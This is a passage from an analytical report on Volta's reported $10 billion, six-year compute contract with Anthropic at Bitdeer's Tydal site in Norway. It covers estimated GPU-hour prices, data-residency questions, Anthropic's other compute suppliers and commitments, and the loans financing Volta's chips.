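Basit told analysts that Tydal was the first deal of its kind with credit support from someone other than a chip vendor or a hyperscaler, and he expected others to copy it. Landlords have accepted letters of credit from ordinary commercial tenants for decades, so the deal is new in its size and in its use of banks instead of a large technology company. If it works, a neocloud could rent a large site without persuading Google or Nvidia to guarantee it. However, Bitdeer would have less protection than Hut 8 has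 at River Bend, and in August it was still waiting for the letters of credit.

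## Anthropic's six-year contract with Volta, August 2026

Bloomberg, Reuters and TechCrunch covered Volta's launch on August 4, but they differed in how firmly they linked it to Anthropic. Bloomberg named Anthropic as the customer, citing unnamed sources. Reuters reported a "$10 billion AI partnership" in a headline that did not name Anthropic, according to the list of coverage in BYOViral's *Anthropic Inks $10 Billion Computing Deal With Cloud Startup* (2026). TechCrunch presented the deal as fact in its headline but wrote "reportedly" in the text, as reproduced in WorldPing's *Anthropic signs $10B deal with AI cloud startup Volta*.

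Cryptopolitan's *Anthropic's Next $10 Billion Wager Depends on Norwegian Hydropower* reports that Volta's chief executive, Anthropic and Bitdeer declined to confirm the customer's name. Haakon Bryhni, the chairman of Tydal Data Center, told Digi.no that he would have liked to name the customer but the agreement did not allow it. The companies would have to stay silent in any case, so their silence is not evidence against Bloomberg's report.

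### What is public

| Term | What is known | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $10 billion | Volta |
| Customer | Anthropic | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Length | Six years | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Site | Tydal, possibly with others | Volta and Bitdeer; Bloomberg for the possibility of others |
| Computers | Nvidia Vera Rubin systems supplied by Dell | Volta and Dell |
| Handover of the halls | Half by December 31, 2026, half by March 31, 2027 | Bitdeer |

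The dates in the last row are when Bitdeer delivers the halls to Volta. Volta then has to install and test the computers before Anthropic can use them, and it has not published a date for that. It has also not disclosed the number of GPUs or the network design, according to StorageReview.

Volta calls the agreement a "strategic partnership", which leaves open whether the $10 billion is a firm commitment or the most that Anthropic might spend. The Energy Mag treats it as a commitment, which is the more likely reading because a statement of intent would be poor security for billions of dollars in loans.

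Bitdeer describes a single end user at Tydal, "a leading AI lab", while Bloomberg reported that only part of the service would come from Tydal. Both can be true, since Anthropic could be the only company using Volta's halls at Tydal and still get some of its $10 billion worth of computing from another Volta site.

Volta's costs suggest that Tydal accounts for a large share of the contract. Volta's rent there comes to about $1.5 billion over the first six years. *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reports that the $5 billion loan banks were marketing in October was for the Norwegian project. Rent and loan repayments would total about $6.5 billion, before interest, electricity or staff. If Volta borrows the full amount and has to repay it within the six years, Tydal probably accounts for at least two thirds of the contract. The share could be smaller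 if the lenders allow more time. This is an estimate from published figures, and none of the companies has disclosed the share.

### What is not public

The most important unknown is whether the contract has a take-or-pay clause, which would make Anthropic pay for capacity it doesn't use. Without one, Anthropic could use and pay for less capacity when it had cheaper computing elsewhere, while Volta would still owe rent and loan payments. Lenders would normally insist on such a clause for a project with one customer, so the contract probably has one.

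It is also unclear whether Anthropic pays anything in advance. A prepayment would reduce what Volta has to borrow but expose Anthropic to a loss if Volta failed before delivering. The size of the planned loan suggests any prepayment is small compared with the cost of the computers.

The penalties for delay matter to both companies. If the whole $10 billion is for Tydal, Anthropic pays an average of $139 million a month once the site is complete. A month's delay in half the capacity would postpone about $69 million of Volta's income. Volta might also have to pay Bitdeer about $9.7 million in rent for that month if the halls were ready and only the computers were late. Contracts of this kind often let the customer cancel after a long delay. Under Nebius's 2025 agreement with Microsoft, for example, Microsoft can cancel any part of the capacity that Nebius delivers late and cannot replace with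 other capacity.

Volta reimburses Bitdeer for electricity, but may pass the bill on to Anthropic. At an assumed five US cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill would be about $58 million a year at full load. So even if the power price doubled, the increase would be a modest problem for Volta compared with a delay of a few months.

The companies have not disclosed any right to renew, or who would pay for the computers after the sixth year. Volta's lease runs four years longer than Anthropic's contract, at an average rent of about $290 million a year. At the same assumed electricity price, Volta would need roughly $350 million a year to cover rent and electricity, about a fifth of what Anthropic pays now. The loan may be repaid by then, so Volta could afford to rent out its old computers cheaply. But the value of six-year-old GPUs in 2033 is hard to predict, when newer chips should do much more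 work with the same electricity.

### The price per megawatt and per GPU-hour

If the full sum buys capacity at Tydal, the price per IT megawatt is

$10 billion ÷ 6 years ÷ 121 megawatts = about $13.8 million per year

For comparison, Bitdeer collects an average of $2.4 million a year per IT megawatt for the halls. Volta charges far more for computing than Bitdeer does for space because Volta has to pay for the chips.

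The price per GPU-hour also depends on how many GPUs Volta installs, which could be anywhere from about 30,000 to 41,000 packages. The formula is the annual payment divided by the number of packages and the 8,760 hours in a year. With 40,000 packages it gives

$1.67 billion ÷ (40,000 × 8,760) = $4.76

| GPU packages at Tydal | If Tydal accounts for all $10 billion | If it accounts for two thirds |
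|---|---|---|
| 30,200 | $6.30 per hour | $4.20 per hour |
| 35,200 (middle estimate) | $5.41 per hour | $3.60 per hour |
| 40,000 | $4.76 per hour | $3.17 per hour |

These figures assume that every GPU is available around the clock for six years and that the price includes electricity. If the six years began for the whole site on December 31, 2026, the three months at half capacity would raise the price by about 2%. The prices are per package, and the price per chip is half that.

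Rent accounts for about 80 cents of the middle estimate of $5.41, and electricity for about 19 cents at the assumed five cents per kilowatt-hour. The remaining $4.40 or so has to cover the computers, interest, staff and any profit.

As a rough comparison, Norwegian press coverage valued the GPU-hours that Tydal Data Center gave away in August 2026 at about $10.50 each. That figure is probably too high because nobody had to pay it, but it is close to CoreWeave's 2025 list price. CoreWeave charged $42 an hour for four GPUs in Nvidia's older GB200 system, or $10.50 each, and advertised discounts of up to 60% to customers who reserved capacity. The full discount lowers the price to $4.20, so Anthropic's estimated price is in the range that a large customer with a long contract could expect.

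Newer chips also do more computing in each GPU-hour. If Tydal has roughly the computing power of 350,000 H100s, Anthropic would pay about 54 cents an hour for the equivalent of one H100. Renting an H100 typically cost $2 to $3 an hour in 2025. The real saving is probably smaller, because programs rarely reach the full speed on a chip's specification sheet, but it helps explain why a lab would wait for new chips when it could rent old ones immediately.

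### What Anthropic gets from dedicated capacity

In a public cloud, a customer competes with others for available machines and may not get thousands of them in the same building. With a dedicated site, Anthropic knows months ahead how much computing it will have. It can choose its own software, decide which jobs run first and keep other companies' programs off the machines. Keeping those programs off helps protect a model's weights, the numbers set during training, which are among an AI lab's most valuable property.

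In return, Anthropic gives up flexibility. If it pays for idle hours, dedicated capacity at $5.41 an hour is cheaper than the $10.50 list price only if Anthropic uses the GPUs more than about half the time. Raghuram and Xu write that large technology companies have bought up much of the short-term capacity this year. A lab that relied on hourly rental might therefore be unable to get enough GPUs at a price it was willing to pay.

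The clearest public indication of what Anthropic will do at Tydal comes from Bryhni, who told Digi.no that the American company would supply AI services to Europe and have many customers in Norway. His description suggests that Anthropic will use the site to run existing models for customers (inference). But Bryhni works for the landlord, and Anthropic can decide what to run.

Vera Rubin systems can handle both training and serving. About 35,000 of these GPUs in one place would be enough for a large training run, especially if all four halls share one fast network. Anthropic seems to use other rented capacity for both purposes. CoreWeave said its capacity would support the "development and deployment" of Claude, and SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave inks multiyear cloud deal with Anthropic* (2026) inferred from this that Anthropic would train and serve models there. Volta has not published a similar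 statement about Tydal.

Demand from European users falls at night, when Anthropic could use the spare GPUs for training or research. The two uses also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, and producing those answers is much the same work as serving customers.

Being close to European users makes little difference to speed. A signal travels about 200,000 kilometers a second in optical fiber. If the cable route from Tydal to Frankfurt is 2,000 kilometers long, a round trip takes about 20 milliseconds. A round trip between the eastern United States and Frankfurt takes perhaps 90 milliseconds. A user who waits several seconds for Claude to finish an answer would hardly notice the difference.

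### Would it keep European customers' data in Europe?

A better reason to serve Europeans from Norway is that some companies and public bodies want their data processed in Europe. Forkast calls Tydal Anthropic's "first dedicated European AI compute footprint" and connects it to demand for "sovereign-grade" computing. The claim depends on the word "dedicated", because Amazon and Google already offered Claude from data centers in the EU. Tydal would add to the European capacity available for Claude.

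Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which includes all EU countries. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied in Norway through the EEA Agreement since July 2018. A German company can therefore send personal data to the Tydal data center without the extra safeguards that the GDPR requires for transfers to many countries outside the EEA.

Norway's EEA membership does not determine where Anthropic will process a particular customer's requests. *Anthropic's Reported $10B Volta AI Deal in Norway* (Ticong, 2026) advises companies that sell or install Claude to ask where the model runs and whether requests can move to another region when a site fails. If Tydal lost power, Anthropic could reroute requests to Virginia unless the contract prohibited it, and the data would then leave Europe. Copies in logs or backups could also be stored elsewhere.

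Remote access can also count as a transfer. Volta has staff in Palo Alto and New York, and Anthropic is based in San Francisco. If employees in the US could read personal data stored in Norway, the GDPR's rules on transfers would normally apply. Those rules allow transfers with suitable safeguards, so this access would not necessarily be illegal, but it would be inconsistent with a promise that nobody outside Europe can see the data.

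Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. A customer worried about this would need a provider outside US jurisdiction or encryption that the provider could not undo. Such encryption is difficult to use with a language model, which normally has to process readable text.

Some contracts require data to stay in the EU, and a data center in Norway would not qualify unless the customer also accepted other EEA countries. Tydal could still be useful to Anthropic in Europe, but customers would need a written promise about where Anthropic processes and stores their data, and no such promise for Tydal is public.

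### Can a company this new deliver?

Volta has never built a site of this size. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the company a week old, but it was about seven months old and had only just launched publicly. The Energy Mag raises the concern that Anthropic depends on both Volta and Bitdeer, because Volta has to arrange the money, buy the computers and set up the service while Bitdeer is still finishing the halls.

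The technology writer Ed Zitron reportedly went further and questioned whether the deal would ever be carried out. According to *Anthropic签署100亿美元挪威算力大单* (钟, 2026), he suspected that the contract might mainly give Volta a better story for raising money. The Chinese article is weak evidence of what he said, because it wrongly calls him an editor at Wired and does not link to his comments, but the objection deserves an answer.

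Volta benefited from the contract, which it announced on the same day that it said it had raised $300 million from investors. But lenders normally ask for a customer contract, so a real one would help Volta raise money as much as an empty one.

Bitdeer's behavior is better evidence that the contract is real. Its lease with Volta could not take effect until Volta had a customer. Bitdeer is a listed company and could be sued for misleading shareholders. It also expected to spend another $500 million on the halls, which would have been reckless without checking that Volta had a customer.

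Lenders evidently saw risks despite the contract. In October, DiMauro and Hoffman described them as skittish and reported high interest rates on Volta's debt. Some of that caution may have been about AI projects in general, since DiMauro and Hoffman presented the loan as a test of the whole market.

Raghuram and Xu argue that Volta can deliver because of its founders' background in finance and the Genesis Cloud team's experience with GPUs. They also count the Norwegian deal as proof that Volta can bring a customer, a site, equipment and money together. The deal does show that Volta can negotiate, but not that it can keep 35,000 GPUs running. A stronger argument is that Volta doesn't have to do everything itself. Ticong reports that Dell is to supply its PowerRack systems and help install them. The halls also follow Nvidia's standard design. Volta's hardest task is probably getting so many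 new computers to work reliably as one system, a job in which even experienced operators lose time to faulty parts and cables.

Anthropic may have little to lose if Volta is late. Payments normally start only when the provider makes the computers available, but there is no public evidence that this contract works that way. If it does, a delay would mainly leave Anthropic short of capacity. Tydal's 121 megawatts equal about 1.4% of the 8.5 gigawatts in Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and with Google and Broadcom, according to The Energy Mag. Anthropic will receive that larger capacity over several years, so losing Tydal in early 2027 would hurt more than losing it after the rest has arrived. Volta and its lenders still have much more at stake in this contract than Anthropic.

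## Anthropic's other compute suppliers, October 2025 to late 2026

Volta's contract is small compared with most of Anthropic's other compute contracts. Between October 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic made computing agreements with at least ten other companies, and several of those agreements are worth more than $30 billion each.

### From October 2025 to April 2026

In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs (tensor processing units), the AI chips that Google designs as an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. It valued the expansion at "tens of billions of dollars" and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. Amazon remained its main partner for training. Anthropic already ran Claude on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs.

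In November, Anthropic announced a $50 billion program with the neocloud Fluidstack to build data centers for Anthropic's own use, starting in Texas and New York. The same month, it agreed to buy $30 billion of computing on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using Nvidia's chips. In return, Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

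By April 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and the company was ordering computing capacity by the gigawatt. On April 6, Anthropic (2026) announced "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027. Google Cloud (2026) said part of this would come through its own cloud service and part as TPUs supplied by Broadcom, a chip company that helps Google make them. Broadcom put its share at about 3.5 gigawatts in a filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Anthropic's use of that share is conditional, according to Verdict. Most of the sites will be in the United States, Hong reports.

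None of the three companies gave a price. A month later, Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) relayed reports that Anthropic would pay Google $200 billion over five years and Broadcom $63 billion by 2027.

CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, also announced Anthropic as a customer in April, without disclosing the deal's value. The following week it sold another $1 billion of bonds without having to pitch them to investors, according to a guest column in The Information. Having Anthropic as a customer may have helped, though CoreWeave had also just expanded a contract with Meta by $21 billion.

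On April 20, Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. It expected to have nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 and was already using over a million Trainium2 chips. Amazon said the deal covers current and future generations of Trainium as well as ordinary processors. Amazon also agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more later.

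### From SpaceX to Anthropic's own data centers

These agreements left Anthropic short of capacity in the meantime, so in May it turned to SpaceX, which had acquired the Colossus data centers in and around Memphis when it merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, according to SpaceX's listing documents, quoted by Willison (2026). Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so the total in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) applies only if neither does. At the full fee, a three-month notice period would cost $3.75 billion.

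Anthropic and SpaceX signed further deals through October, for a total of up to $120.5 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, became a supplier before August. Anthropic plans to buy up to 2 gigawatts of its GPUs, and AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The companies want the hardware running in 2027 but had not chosen data centers for it when they announced the deal, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*.

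Three weeks after Volta's launch, Bloomberg reported a contract with Nscale, a neocloud that also has sites in Glomfjord and Narvik. The six-year, $45 billion contract covers about 460 megawatts at Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia, Digi.no reports. On August 31, a single unnamed source described another contract, worth $35 billion, with the Nvidia-backed neocloud Lambda. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) places it at a Hut 8 project in Nueces County, Texas. The site has roughly 350 megawatts and will use Nvidia GPUs, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*. Current or former Bitcoin-mining companies are the landlords or developers at three of the sites meant for Anthropic: Tydal, Nueces County and Hut 8's River Bend in Louisiana.

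Anthropic later confirmed both contracts in the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), which it filed on October 26. The prospectus covers the deal with Lambda and, according to *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (Resvoll, 2026), describes extensive obligations to Nscale.

The prospectus also introduced "Anthropic Direct", a plan to lease chips and have partners run them in buildings reserved for Anthropic. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. The first such building opened in 2026, and Fluidstack provides development and operations services, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). In November, Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for $3.4 billion, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn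 of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). The generators' capacity is nearly 13 times the gross capacity of Volta's halls at Tydal.

Anthropic Direct could become a problem for Volta, because Anthropic is learning to arrange buildings and chips itself. When the compute contract ends, Anthropic will have less need for an intermediary.

| Date | Supplier | Chips | Capacity | Value | Term | Place | Announced or reported |
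|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Google | TPUs | Over 1 GW | Tens of billions of dollars | Not public | Not public | Announced |
| Nov 2025 | Fluidstack | Not public | Not public | $50 billion | Not public | Texas, New York | Announced |
| Nov 2025 | Microsoft, with Nvidia | Nvidia GPUs | Up to 1 GW | $30 billion | Not public | Azure sites | Announced |
| Apr 2026 | Google and Broadcom | TPUs | Multiple GW, 3.5 of them through Broadcom | $200 billion to Google, $63 billion to Broadcom | Five years for Google | Mostly US | Announced; values and term reported |
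| Apr 2026 | CoreWeave | Nvidia GPUs | Not public | Not public | Several years | Not public | Announced |
| Apr 2026 | Amazon | Trainium | Up to 5 GW | Over $100 billion | Ten years | Not public | Announced |
| May–Oct 2026 | SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Not public | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029, with exit rights | Memphis area for the first deal | In both companies' filings |
| Before Aug 2026 | AMD | AMD GPUs | Up to 2 GW | Not public | From 2027 | Undecided | Announced |
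| Aug 2026 | Volta | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 121 MW at Tydal | $10 billion | Six years | Tydal, possibly others | Announced; customer and term reported |
| Aug 2026 | Nscale | Not public | About 460 MW | $45 billion | Six years | West Virginia | Reported, then in the prospectus |
| Aug 2026 | Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About 350 MW | $35 billion | Not public | Texas | Reported, then in the prospectus |
| 2026 | Chip leases for Anthropic Direct | Not public | Not public | $125.2 billion | Five years | Dedicated sites | In the prospectus |

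The values in the table can't simply be added up. The leases for Anthropic Direct, for example, may include some of the Broadcom chips from the April agreement.

### Volta and Nscale compared

Nscale is the best comparison for Volta. Both are young neoclouds that agreed in August 2026 to supply Anthropic for six years. Nscale's price is

$45 billion ÷ 6 years ÷ 460 megawatts = about $16.3 million per megawatt per year

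which is 18% more than the $13.8 million estimated for Volta.

The comparison works only if both contracts cover the same services. Both almost certainly include the computers. Nscale's price is about seven times Bitdeer's average rent at Tydal, which is too much for data halls alone. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Anthropic is renting AI capacity from Nscale rather than just data halls.

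Volta's figure is based on 121 IT megawatts, but it is unclear from the reports whether Nscale's 460 megawatts are IT or gross. If they are gross, they should be compared with Volta's 133 gross megawatts, which cost $12.5 million each per year. Nscale would then be 30% more expensive. The gap would be wider if some of Volta's $10 billion pays for computing outside Tydal.

Electricity explains little of the difference. If Nscale's price includes power and Volta's doesn't, electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour would account for about $0.5 million of the $2.5 million gap. Nscale may also be using different chips or delivering on a different schedule. Anthropic may have paid less at Tydal because Volta had no track record, or because the site already had its grid connection and most of its buildings. At Nscale's price, 121 megawatts for six years would cost $11.8 billion.

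The length of Lambda's contract is not public, but if it also runs six years, the price is about $16.7 million per megawatt per year. Volta's price therefore looks somewhat low, though two other contracts with uncertain terms are not enough to establish a market price.

The same method doesn't work for Amazon, because $100 billion is the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend and 5 gigawatts is the maximum capacity it can get. Dividing $100 billion by ten years and 5 gigawatts gives only $2 million per megawatt per year, which is less than Bitdeer charges for the halls alone.

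### Volta's share of the total

In early September 2026, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* added up the agreements Anthropic had made since October 2025. According to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), they cover 14.8 gigawatts for use over the coming years, excluding the 1 to 2 gigawatts Anthropic had reserved earlier. Volta's $10 billion is 1.9% of the $517 billion, and Tydal's 121 megawatts are 0.8% of the 14.8 gigawatts.

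The count probably includes Volta. The values published by then add up to $515 billion, which is almost the same total: $200 billion for Google, $100 billion for Amazon, $50 billion for Fluidstack, $45 billion each for SpaceX and Nscale, $35 billion for Lambda, $30 billion for Microsoft and $10 billion for Volta. If The Information used this method, it counted SpaceX's contract at full value despite the right to leave, and it either left out Broadcom's $63 billion or treated it as part of Google's. The match could also be a coincidence.

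AMD's 2 gigawatts have no published price and Amazon's 5 gigawatts have only a minimum one, so both add much more to the total power than to the total spending. Volta's larger share of the spending than of the power therefore does not mean that it is expensive.

Anthropic's prospectus showed commitments to at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, of which at least $389.9 billion was for Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Subtracting those purchases and the Nscale and Lambda contracts leaves less than $6 billion, which is too little to include Volta's $10 billion. This is weak evidence against the contract, because the published figures are minimums. Anthropic may also count Volta's capacity as a lease rather than a cloud purchase, as accountants often do with equipment reserved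 for a single customer.

### Why Anthropic has so many suppliers

The simplest reason is that no supplier could deliver enough in time. Demand for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programming and office work, took the company by surprise in 2026, The Information reports. In April, OpenAI, a competitor, called Anthropic's failure to buy enough computing a "strategic misstep," according to GeekWire. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it underestimated its needs in the past, Global Data Center Hub reports.

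SpaceX could supply computers in the month it signed, while most of the Broadcom and AMD capacity would not arrive before 2027. Short-term capacity like SpaceX's costs more. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its spending on short-term capacity at $5.0 billion for one quarter. Tydal falls in between, with a long contract but halls due within months.

Anthropic also has reason to avoid depending on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three sell AI products that compete with Claude, and the prospectus warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports. They could also learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. Other suppliers give Anthropic some leverage on price, but probably less than their number suggests. Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft account for about 82% of the minimum cloud purchases in the prospectus, and a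 neocloud with 121 megawatts can't replace any of them.

Using several kinds of chip gives Anthropic a more credible alternative to any one supplier. It has built software that assigns each job to a suitable chip, choosing among Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. If Nvidia raises its prices, Anthropic can place more of its next order with Google or Amazon.

Forkast overstates the protection Anthropic gets from using different locations when it says that no single political or supply-chain failure could stop Claude. Of the individual sites in the table with a known location, only Tydal is outside the United States. All four kinds of chip also depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so a disruption there would affect nearly every supplier. Spreading the computers over many sites does protect Anthropic against local power failures and construction delays.

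Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD, which supply Anthropic with compute, have also invested in it or agreed to do so. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue targets. Broadcom supports Anthropic in other ways, including by guaranteeing part of the debt that pays for TPUs, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

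### What it costs to have so many

A program written for Nvidia's GPUs doesn't run on a TPU. For each type of chip, engineers have to rewrite the parts that most affect speed and check that the model's answers are still as good. Mistakes can be hard to find. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of several faults that had made Claude's answers worse for weeks. One was a wrong setting on TPU servers that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another, in the software that translates programs for TPUs, could make the model skip the most likely next word.

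Tydal should add little to this burden, because Anthropic already runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs at several other suppliers and mostly has to adapt its programs to a newer generation of the chips.

The smaller suppliers can also fail to deliver. The technology analyst Patience, citing the amended prospectus, reports that Lambda missed a lease deadline, which gives Anthropic the right to end their $34.9 billion contract. Patience also reports that up to $44.6 billion of business with Nscale depends on financing that Nscale has not yet found. Nscale applied to go public in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*), and a listing could provide some of the money.

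These two cases are the best available guide to the risk at Volta, which also needs to raise most of its money from others. Nvidia said in November that its support for neoclouds would be "disciplined and selective", and available only once a company has its own financing and working capacity. This should matter less at Tydal, where Volta's investors say there is no Nvidia backstop.

SpaceX is a strong supplier, but it can give notice on one of its two agreements with Anthropic from January 2027 and on the other from March. Together the agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX could withdraw this capacity before replacement capacity is ready.

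Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power and data center agreements run 20 years, require it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, and don't limit the fuel costs that the supplier can pass on. Anthropic's leases for Broadcom's chips run only five years, so it will have to keep filling these buildings with new chips or pay for them empty.

### Commitments against revenue

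Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from under $300 billion to almost $900 billion, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum purchases, June 30 | Global Data Center Hub |
| $321.4 billion | Signed leases that had not started, June 30 | Global Data Center Hub |
| At least $475 billion | Future cloud purchases | Kahn |
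| $542–567 billion | Commitments, including $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases | Kahn |
| About $895 billion | Computing commitments in the amended prospectus, November | Patience |

These categories overlap, so adding them would count some contracts twice. Forlini dates $417 billion of the commitments to December 31, 2025, but this is probably a misreading, because Global Data Center Hub reports only $54.6 billion in fixed purchases as of that date.

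Anthropic does not have to pay the full value of these contracts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion in seven contracts, of which $441 billion (70%) is non-cancellable. Cape Fear Advisors reports that the amended prospectus classes $213.8 billion as conditional or terminable. Much of that capacity depends on suppliers first securing money, buildings or permits.

Anthropic's latest published quarterly revenue is $11.6 billion, for the second quarter of 2026, or about $46 billion annualized. Patience puts the payments due over the 12 months from November at $70 billion, so revenue would have to grow by half just to cover computing. At the second-quarter rate, $895 billion equals 19 years of revenue, but this overstates the burden because the payments are spread over many years and revenue is growing quickly.

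Anthropic took in $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025, Tully reports. If its computing costs rose to $70 billion a year, it would need around $146 billion in annual revenue to keep the same ratio, or about three times its annualized second-quarter revenue. That seems achievable given that revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and second-quarter revenue was about two and a half times first-quarter revenue.

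Anthropic also held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its November listing raised about $81 billion, though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders who sold their shares. It also has unmet demand. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, cited by Patience, 62% of companies using Claude and 37% of those using ChatGPT said that usage limits or capacity shortages had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days.

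The case against these commitments is that Anthropic's growth could slow. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, Kahn reports. It is trying to move large customers to multi-year agreements with minimum payments, but expects its growth rate to decline. If a competitor forced it to cut prices, it could earn less for the same work while its computing bill stayed the same.

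Borrowing from suppliers delays part of the bill but makes it larger. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for chip rent. Interest on the notes, normally 9% a year, is added to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of rent left unpaid for five years would become $1.56 billion.

Anthropic can probably afford its commitments through 2027. After that, it needs several more years of strong growth, and if demand for AI fell generally, its suppliers would struggle to rent the capacity to anyone else. Anthropic can easily afford the Volta contract, which at about $1.7 billion a year would take 3.6% of its revenue even at the second-quarter rate. The main risk to Volta's income is that Anthropic's much larger commitments to other suppliers become unaffordable before the six-year contract ends.

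## Borrowing the money for the chips, August to December 2026

JPMorgan began approaching lenders in late August 2026, when only the $5 billion total was public. By mid-October, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs were offering investors two six-year loans to Volta, totaling $5.012 billion. 李's *不予兜底！高盛、摩根大通拒绝承销11%高息AI芯片贷，AI融资风险谁来接？* gives the terms, citing Bloomberg and the data provider PitchBook. One loan, the *chip loan*, is $3.712 billion for about 36,000 Nvidia GPUs. The other, the *deposit loan*, is $1.3 billion and secures the letters of credit that protect Bitdeer.

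The total of 36,000 GPUs is close to the earlier estimate of 35,200 based on Tydal's power supply. At 72 GPU packages per rack, 36,000 would fill exactly 500 racks.

Both loans carry interest at SOFR, the benchmark rate for dollar loans, plus 6.25 to 6.5 percentage points. Investors pay $97 to $98 for every $100 Volta must repay, which raises their yield to 11.21–11.75%. These figures imply a benchmark of about 4.5%, so Volta would pay nearly 11% interest on the full amount it owes but receive $100 million to $150 million less.

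### Signs of caution, and whether the loan closed

Banks usually underwrite a whole package like this, which means they promise to provide the money themselves if too few investors want the loans. They underwrote only the $1.3 billion for Volta, according to *不再兜底 高盛摩通拒絕承銷一筆SI晶片貸款* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. They offered the chip loan on a "best efforts" basis, so if investors didn't want it, Volta would not get the money.

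DiMauro and Hoffman cite the high interest rate and a credit-rating provision as signs that lenders were nervous. Such provisions typically require a borrower to obtain a rating by a certain date, or adjust the interest rate when a rating changes. Either would make sense here, since no agency had rated the two loans. Many funds and insurers can hold only a limited amount of unrated debt, so unrated loans have fewer potential buyers.

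Some of the caution had little to do with Volta. Companies had borrowed roughly $600 billion for data centers and AI since the previous year, The Next Web reports, which left many investors already holding a lot of similar debt. In November JPMorgan and Citigroup also sought investors to take on part of the risk of AI loans that the banks kept on their books, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026).

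Investors had until October 14 to commit to the chip loan. The Business Times reported that month that the banks had raised the yield to attract investors. The day before the deadline, 李 still said only that the rate might rise, so the increase probably came later, and the final yield may be above 11.75%.

There is no known report that the loan closed. On December 5, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) listed AI hardware financings that had closed and others that were still pending, and Volta's loan was on neither list. But the lists are selective, and the collapse of a $5 billion loan would probably have made news too. The loan may well have closed quietly, but its final size and price are unknown.

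### Is this Azora's $5 billion?

Volta had announced a $5 billion program with the investment firm Azora three weeks before JPMorgan's approach became public. The Next Web pointed out in August that nobody had explained whether JPMorgan was raising that money or another $5 billion.

The October terms make it very likely that the banks' debt sale and Azora's program are separate. The banks were selling debt to outside investors for one site in Norway, while Azora's program is for future sites and is probably equity. Azora could still provide equity for Tydal, because lenders rarely pay for all of the computers.

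### Borrowing $1.3 billion to leave it in the bank

Volta does not have enough money of its own to repay a bank that paid out under the letters of credit, so it planned to borrow the $1.3 billion and leave the cash as security.

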